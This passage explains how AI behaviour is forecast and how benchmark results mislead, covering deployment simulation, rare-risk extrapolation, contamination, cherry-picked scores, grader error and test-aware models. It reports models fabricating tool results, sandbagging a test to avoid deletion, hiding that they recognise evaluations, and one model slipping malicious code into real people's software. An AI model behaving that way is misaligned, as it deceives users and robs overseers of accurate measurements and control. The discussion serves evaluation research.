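6. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

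If 20 of 200,000 new answers confirmed a refund that never happened, the forecast would be 10 such answers per 100,000. The last step makes it possible to prove that forecast wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic, so it provides little evidence about an assistant like the shop's.

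Williams and colleagues pre-registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by publicly filing the forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the results. They filed a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised one on 20 April, after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they were made after the release. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

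### How close the forecasts came

The error of a forecast is the larger of the forecast rate and the real rate divided by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across the releases. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI puts its worst errors at roughly ten times, which would mean a forecast of 100 or 1.

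The next table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
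| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast this increase well. For fabricated facts, the simulation's forecast was less accurate than assuming the rate would not change.

That assumption was one of two baselines in the study. The simulation's forecasts were closer than this baseline's for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score under the pre-registered rule was no better (*p* = 0.66). The other baseline was the rate calculated from Challenging Prompts, which covers nine behaviours. The simulation was closer on six of them (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation had been closer on eight of the nine.

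OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of 11 of these. Across three releases, it predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Developers most need to foresee changes this large, but they can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much. Choosing these cases afterwards also guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. On the nine behaviours that changed less, the simulation was closer on only three. Across changes of all sizes, it got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Deployment Simulation therefore looks useful for warning of large changes, but there's no good evidence yet that it generally estimates rates better than the no-change forecast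 does.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic but presents it as a web search, was both the method's main success and its worst failure. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their audit found it, so the method could have warned OpenAI before the real release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

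For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changes in the conversations, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, probably because it generated answers through different software from the live service. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

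OpenAI has since changed the software. In July 2026 it ran GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and got a median error of 1.2 times for harmful content. That figure leaves out the effect of changing user behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the 1.5. In the same system card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. Outsiders have little reason to trust a forecast if its author can change the method before anyone checks the result.

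### When the model uses tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. If the shop replayed the lamp conversation with working tools, the candidate model might send the customer a second refund, but disconnecting the tools would mean testing the model under conditions it will never face in real use.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 wrote the new answers, and whenever it called a tool, GPT-5.4 generated the result. GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. In the shop's case, the simulating model could answer a lookup of the lamp order with the result from the original conversation.

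A third model then had to tell the real continuation of each session from a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds tuning the instructions of both the imitator and the judge, so this shows only that this judge couldn't find a difference. The result would be more convincing if a judge from outside the project also failed.

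Realism matters partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from traditional evaluations.

### What replay can't foresee

OpenAI's limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages leaves out the rarest failures. One that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays. Replaying more conversations helps, but the number needed grows in proportion to the failure's rarity.

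The forecast also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the last one. A new feature, a news event or the start of the school year can change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. Even then, people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. The method also replays only one answer per conversation, so it can't show further failures that arise from the user's reaction to that answer. However, preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

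Some of the behaviours are visible only in the model's written reasoning. For example, a grader can tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake if the reasoning shows that the model had evidence against the claim. If future models' written reasoning reveals less, the measured rate could fall even though the behaviour stays just as common.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The most obvious obstacle for outsiders is that the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Volunteers had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access. Sheahan and Carroll replaced the final answer in about 100,000 of them with one from a newer model, then compared the resulting failure rates with those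 in OpenAI's real traffic.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 24 (too high) or 4 (too low) from WildChat, and 17.5 or 5.7 from private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. These results are surprising because the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

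The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with longer, tool-based work, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little work of that kind. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check their forecasts against private data. An independent auditor could not do this, and would need early access to the model to make any forecast before release. Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking of 11 of these models almost matched a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This suggests that the two methods measure something in common,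 but nobody has compared the WildChat results with the other companies' real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test with no failures can't rule out rare ones, as the rule of three shows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from such a test by measuring how close each request came to failing. Their measure, which they call elicitation probability, is the chance that a single answer to the request shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester who tries two requests once each may get safe answers to both, even if one would produce an unsafe answer once in a million attempts and the other once in fifty.

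The riskiest of 100,000 requests will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest of 1,000. To forecast how much higher, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so extrapolating it never leads to a probability above 1. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score higher than ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm lies roughly on a straight line:

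log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The method estimates *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of *n* requests, the riskiest one should be at about the level that only 1 in *n* requests exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives that level, *Q*(*n*), and reversing the conversion gives the forecast:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

highest elicitation probability ≈ exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*)))

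Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
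| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples approach one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale. They justify this choice by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts work. They also assume that the test is large enough for its ten highest scores to show the shape of the tail, and that later requests come from the same distribution as the test. The last assumption would fail if an attacker learned from each refusal.

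Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tests its method on generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. It measures how likely Claude models were to answer each request with one particular harmful sentence, then uses small samples of requests to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. It highlights the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, and 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

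Across all sample sizes the results were weaker, and the typical forecast missed by a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of 250. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In another experiment, Claude answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The Gumbel method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

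Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each request and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about a thousandfold, far less than the step from a test to billions of real requests.

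Many requests that are each low-risk can also together make a failure likely. If each of 10,000 requests has a one in 10,000 probability of eliciting an unwanted answer, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is 63%.

The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, which normally take thousands of answers per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to get them with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then weight each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered copy misbehaves in 20% of its answers, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those bad answers, the original's rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Altering the copy requires the model's weights, so only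 the provider can do this for a closed model.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase harmful questions 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question to a small Llama model, the chance rose from about 1 in 7 million with the original wording to about 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. A test with only one phrasing of each question can therefore miss most of the risk. When the researchers included many phrasings in the test set, they could predict the worst case among unseen phrasings fairly accurately.

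### Scoring developers on their predictions

If a developer understands its model, it should be able to predict the results of tests it hasn't run. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024), written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes testing developers on this. In its main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model and submits its own test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The developer reads a description of the new tests but can't run them, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then runs the tests and counts the correct predictions. If the developer scores poorly, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

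Chan raises several objections himself. A developer that doubts its test results could run more tests. If these also suggest that the model is safe, it may not matter that some details came as a surprise. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case the scores wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. And if the regulator punishes developers mainly for underestimating what a model can do, they'll learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

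The objection about running more tests is a good one for common failures, which more tests will reveal. It is weaker for rare failures and new kinds of use, because the developer has to rely on prediction for those anyway.

Choosing the standard for a good score is difficult. Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but if a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests a comparison group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, which avoids this problem. OpenAI's results show why a comparison is necessary. Across three releases, its forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), largely because some behaviours are always far more common than others. The no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 benefits from the same regularity and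 did just as well.

Deployment Simulation removes one difficulty in Chan's plan, that of stopping developers from secretly running the tests in advance, because the real conversations used to check its forecasts haven't happened yet. But OpenAI chose the behaviours, wrote the grader's instructions, revised the forecasts after release and scored them itself. A regulator could require a developer to file its forecasts before release and to keep a working copy of the simulation and grader until someone has scored the forecasts. The developer could still improve its methods for the next model, and forecasts like those for GPT-5.5 would no longer go unchecked.

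## When does a test result mislead?

Suppose two providers publish scores of 94% and 91% on the same customer-service benchmark. A shop picks the model with 94%, and its handling of refunds gets worse. Chance might explain this, and a longer test would have reduced that risk. But some errors, which statisticians call bias, stay the same size however long the test is. If the answer key is wrong, running the test 10,000 times only produces a narrower interval around the wrong number. To correct for bias, a tester has to know where it comes from and whether it raises or lowers the score.

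### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. In Google DeepMind's announcement of a new testing method, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who sees the exam paper in advance and gets a meaningless perfect score. Contamination is usually partial:

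measured score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *m*

Here *c* is the share of questions the model has seen, *a* is its accuracy on unseen questions and *m* is its accuracy on seen ones. A model that answers 60% of unseen questions and 95% of seen ones correctly will score 67% if it has seen a fifth of the test. On a safety test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse the requests in the test while still answering similar ones.

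*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of the problem. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger. The second result makes comparisons of the leading models harder to trust, because those models are among the largest and outsiders can't search their training data.

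Training on questions similar to those in a test can be enough to raise a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a model several times on the same total amount of data, raising the share that came from the Arena from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. The Arena's operators object that a language model, not a person, marks ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That objection is fair for claims about the Arena, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one benchmark without improving much elsewhere.

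The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. If the model in the example gets 67% on 200 old questions and 60% on 200 new ones, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so chance could explain the gap. With the same scores on 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error is 2.1 points and chance is an unlikely explanation. The new questions also have to be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic showed. The shop can more easily test the model on customer messages written after its training ended. These can't have been in the training data, and they are the requests the shop cares about.

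Even a private benchmark can leak, because testing a closed model through its API means sending the questions to the model's owner in plain text. Contracts and promises not to store the questions reduce this risk, but the questions could still end up in a later training run by accident. Private tests also require the public to trust the evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, which it defines as organisations that hide some or all of their testing process.

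### Selective reporting

A provider can also get an inflated score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best of two scores will be 0.56σ too high, the best of ten 1.5σ and the best of 27 about 2σ.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year. The Arena didn't require providers to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

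The researchers tested how much luck was involved by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, points out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a provider exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score. The intervals extend about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

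LMArena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. This argument is sound for the part of the advantage that comes from luck, since votes cast after the provider has made its choice can't have influenced that choice. If a provider tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena therefore plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. LMArena also criticises a simulation in the paper that showed much larger gains. The size of those gains depended on a spread that the researchers had picked themselves, so the real submissions are better evidence than the simulation.

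The operators also argue that it is good to help providers find their best model. Versions do differ in quality, and some of the 38-point gap between the two larger models may have been real. But the version that wins the most votes on the Arena isn't necessarily the best at anything else. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version Meta had released for download. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply to the paper didn't address the unpublished scores, which would have helped people judge how good a company's models usually are.

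The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured providers knew they could test so many versions. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone. It also says it tested nine unreleased models in early 2025 for Cohere, which employs several of the researchers. The researchers disclose that they have submitted models to the leaderboard. These points don't change the statistical effect of picking the best of many scores.

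Reporting the highest score from several versions of a model can be the cautious choice in a safety report. Anthropic reported the highest results for dangerous capabilities across several internal versions of Opus 4.7, which made the model look more dangerous. For ordinary scores, a customer should ask how many versions the provider tested and which snapshot got the result. Rerunning the benchmark on the snapshot offered through the API gives a score that wasn't picked for being the highest, and may also show that the published score came from a different version.

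### Weak elicitation

Contamination and selective reporting usually make a model look better than it is, but poor elicitation can make it look worse. Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. If the shop's assistant has no access to the order database, it can't know that a customer paid £40, so a tester can't judge its skill with refunds from the ones it gets wrong.

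An output limit can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a reasoning model solves 90% of problems when it has room to finish, but the tester's limit cuts off a fifth of its answers before they reach a result. The grader will mark those answers wrong. If the model would otherwise have got 90% of them right too, it will score 72%, and the tester can't tell from the score alone that the limit lowered it.

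Changing only the instructions can affect a model's score a little or a lot. The length limit in Claude Code's system prompt lowered scores only slightly, but in Beesetty's study, better instructions greatly improved Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the human judges. Anyone who had stopped after Beesetty's first prompt would have concluded that Sonnet 5 couldn't do the task. Because the effects vary this much, testers can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard number of points.

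Long reasoning made some models worse at ignoring noise in *AgentNoiseBench*, so turning every setting up to the maximum isn't reliable either. The tester has to try several combinations, which brings back the problem of selective reporting. Someone who publishes the best score from 27 prompts is choosing partly by luck, just like a company that tests 27 versions. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another. Before counting failures, the tester should also count how many answers hit the output limit and how many tool calls broke.

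A developer may do all this well and still mislead the shop. If it reports results at the highest effort with ten tools, and the shop runs the model at medium effort with two, the published score overstates how well the model will work for the shop. Strong elicitation is useful for finding out whether a model can do something at all, especially something dangerous. To predict wrong refunds, the shop needs to test the model in the harness its customers will use.

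### Faulty questions and graders

A model can fail a test because the test is wrong. τ-bench has errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If they all caused a correct agent to fail, a perfect agent would score 52%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the agent would have to be reproducing mistakes in the answer key, possibly from memory. A setup error can also make a task impossible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, and no model could have solved it.

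Automatic graders add errors of their own. A strict program can reject correct code because of the formatting marks around it. A language model acting as judge copes better with unusual formats, but it makes mistakes in both directions:

measured success rate = *p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *p* is the true success rate, *r* is the share of right answers the judge rejects, and *w* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The table shows the result for a hypothetical judge that rejects 3% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones.

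| True success rate | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43.4% |
| 50% | 63.5% |
| 90% | 90.3% |
| 99% | 96.3% |

The same judge makes weak models look much better than they are and very good models look worse, which narrows the measured gap between them. In the last row, which matters most to anyone interested in rare failures, the assistant fails 1% of the time, but the judge marks 3.7% of its answers as failures, and about four-fifths of those answers are correct.

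Real judges can be worse than this. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to mark 224 answers that secondary-school students wrote in mathematics exams. The judges had the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, but none matched the human expert's mark more than 38% of the time. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two points or more on 26% of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 49%. A second person who marked 50 of the answers gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them and was never off by two points or more, so an unclear marking scheme doesn't explain the judges' errors.

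Mao and colleagues also had the judges mark 224 solutions that models wrote in the style of students, which is more relevant to testing language models. All four judges marked these more accurately than the real students' solutions. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 13% of them, compared with 29% for the real students, but GPT-5.2 was still that far off on 27%. A judge that performs well on answers written by models may therefore do badly on text written by people, such as customers' messages. When the researchers examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors, the most common kind was giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. These judges date from around the end of 2025. Newer ones may be better, but testers can find out only by checking the judge they use.

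That check requires people to mark a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives estimates of *r* and *w*, and the tester can then solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (measured rate − *w*) / (1 − *r* − *w*)

For the last row of the table, this correctly returns 99%. But if the sample estimate of *r* had been 2% instead of 3%, the result would have been 97.5%, raising the estimated failure rate from 1% to 2.5%. When failures are rare, it is safer for a person to read every answer the judge rejects, which is only about 37 answers in a test of 1,000 requests. Reading a smaller sample of the accepted answers shows how many failures the judge is missing.

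### When the model recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented findings from tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

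A model's suspicion that it is being tested threatens tests of behaviour more directly than tests of skill. Recognising that a mathematics problem comes from an exam doesn't give a model the solution. But a test of behaviour is meant to show what a model does when it takes the situation to be real, which the test can't show if the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it takes to be real and 1% of cases it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be about 1.4%, while the rate in real use, where it is rarely suspicious, will be close to 10%.

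Tests of skill can also mislead. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such a result understates the model's ability, as weak elicitation does, but better prompts and tools may not correct it.

The figure of 96% doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and if it considered this just as often in real conversations, it would behave the same in both. GPT-5.2, for example, labelled OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. Anthropic's own measurements come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator uses tools that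 read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of a test is present. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links this awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far. The objection is important, because a low rate of misbehaviour can mean either that training worked or that the model was on its guard. AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed over this. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed on whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they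 recognised the evaluation.

A model can also misbehave while believing it is being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count an attack as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought nobody was real. This seems right, since a model that makes such mistakes in a test could also make them when its targets are real.

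Reading what a model writes is a poor way to detect whether it has recognised a test. IAPS cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployments. Another is to intervene inside the model. In a technique called steering, researchers alter the model's internal activity while it runs. They can, for example, suppress the signs that it has detected a possible test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because they may soon be unable to verify strong safety claims without it. The shop will never have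 that access, but it can compare its test results with a hand-checked sample of real conversations. If the assistant breaks the refund policy much more often with customers than in tests, one possible reason is that it detects when it is being tested.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to run a private benchmark on a closed model without showing the evaluators the model's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses to them. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software, had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI, using only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

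The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that others can verify. A test proceeds like this:

1. One party rents the enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the memory with it, so that the cloud company can't read the contents.
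3. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. Both parties compare this hash with the one they expect, and go no further if it differs.
4. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the marking code. Each side can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
5. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.
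6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was already well behind Google's best. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code reviews were the main obstacle. They give no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety.

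The pilot's protection also had gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code or confirm that the code used only approved operations, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software. The method is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against a user. In the pilot, the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Running later tests on another company's cloud would remove part of this problem, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

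Even a perfect enclave protects mainly against future contamination. It can't remove similar questions that were already in the training data, and it doesn't stop a provider from submitting the best of many versions or later changing the model behind its API. The evaluator can still choose a poor prompt or set too short an output limit. Secrecy may also make faulty questions harder to find, because the people who know the model best can't look at the questions it got wrong. The model still receives every prompt, so an enclave doesn't make it harder for the model to recognise a request for weapon instructions as a test.

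## What may be concluded in public from a success, a failure or a score?

Suppose a customer posts a screenshot of a shop's assistant refunding £50 for a £40 lamp, with the caption "AI can't even do a refund". In the same week, the provider announces that its model scores 94% on a customer-service benchmark and is better than its rivals. The screenshot and the score may both be genuine, but neither a single failure nor a benchmark score is enough to prove the claim made from it.

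### Four claims and what each one needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It can do this | One success that someone has checked | Counting a lucky guess or a memorised answer |
| It does this reliably | Many attempts at a fair sample of tasks, in the harness people will use | Generalising from a demonstration |
| It cannot do this | Repeated failures with several good prompts, tools and settings | Trying one prompt |
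| It is better than another model | Both models' results on the same tasks, with an interval for the difference | Comparing two published scores |

A single success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, because the claim means that at least one attempt would succeed under some conditions. The claim that a model cannot do the task covers every prompt, setting and random draw, so one failure, which covers only one combination of them, does not prove it.

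Whoever checks a success has to rule out luck, copying and human help before concluding that the model can do the task. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, but it won't produce a long computer-checked proof. If a person picked the best of 50 outputs, the model can still do the task, but the published result should also mention the other 49.

A claim that one model is better than another can easily be wrong. If two models each solve a hard problem half the time and a tester tries each once, there is a 25% chance that the first succeeds and the second fails, which makes the first look better when the two are equally good at the problem. Which model is better can also depend on the user. If one assistant gets refunds wrong mainly on discounted orders and another gets 4% of all refunds wrong, the first may do better in a shop with few discounts and worse in a shop with many.

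### Does repeated failure prove anything?

In 2020, when people were first trying out OpenAI's GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The remark echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Dijkstra's point applies to reliability, since no run of successes proves that a program never fails. A failure likewise didn't prove that GPT-3 lacked an ability, because the prompt might have been badly written or had too few examples, or the sampling settings might have been wrong.

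A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes an extreme case in which a prompt's most likely answer is wrong. At temperature 0, the model will give that wrong answer every time, but someone who drew several answers at temperature 1 and ranked them might almost always get the right one. A thousand repetitions at temperature 0 therefore provide little more evidence than one. The commenter also complains that critics share bad samples even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones.

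Taken literally, though, Branwen's remark would make any claim of ability impossible to disprove, because a believer could always blame the prompt. GPT-3 had become known for giving serious answers to nonsense questions, and its defenders replied that it could recognise nonsense if the prompt let it answer "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested this claim, adding three examples to the prompt to help GPT-3 and allowing it to answer "I don't know". He reported every question he asked with that prompt. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he tried some of the questions with the original prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers instead.

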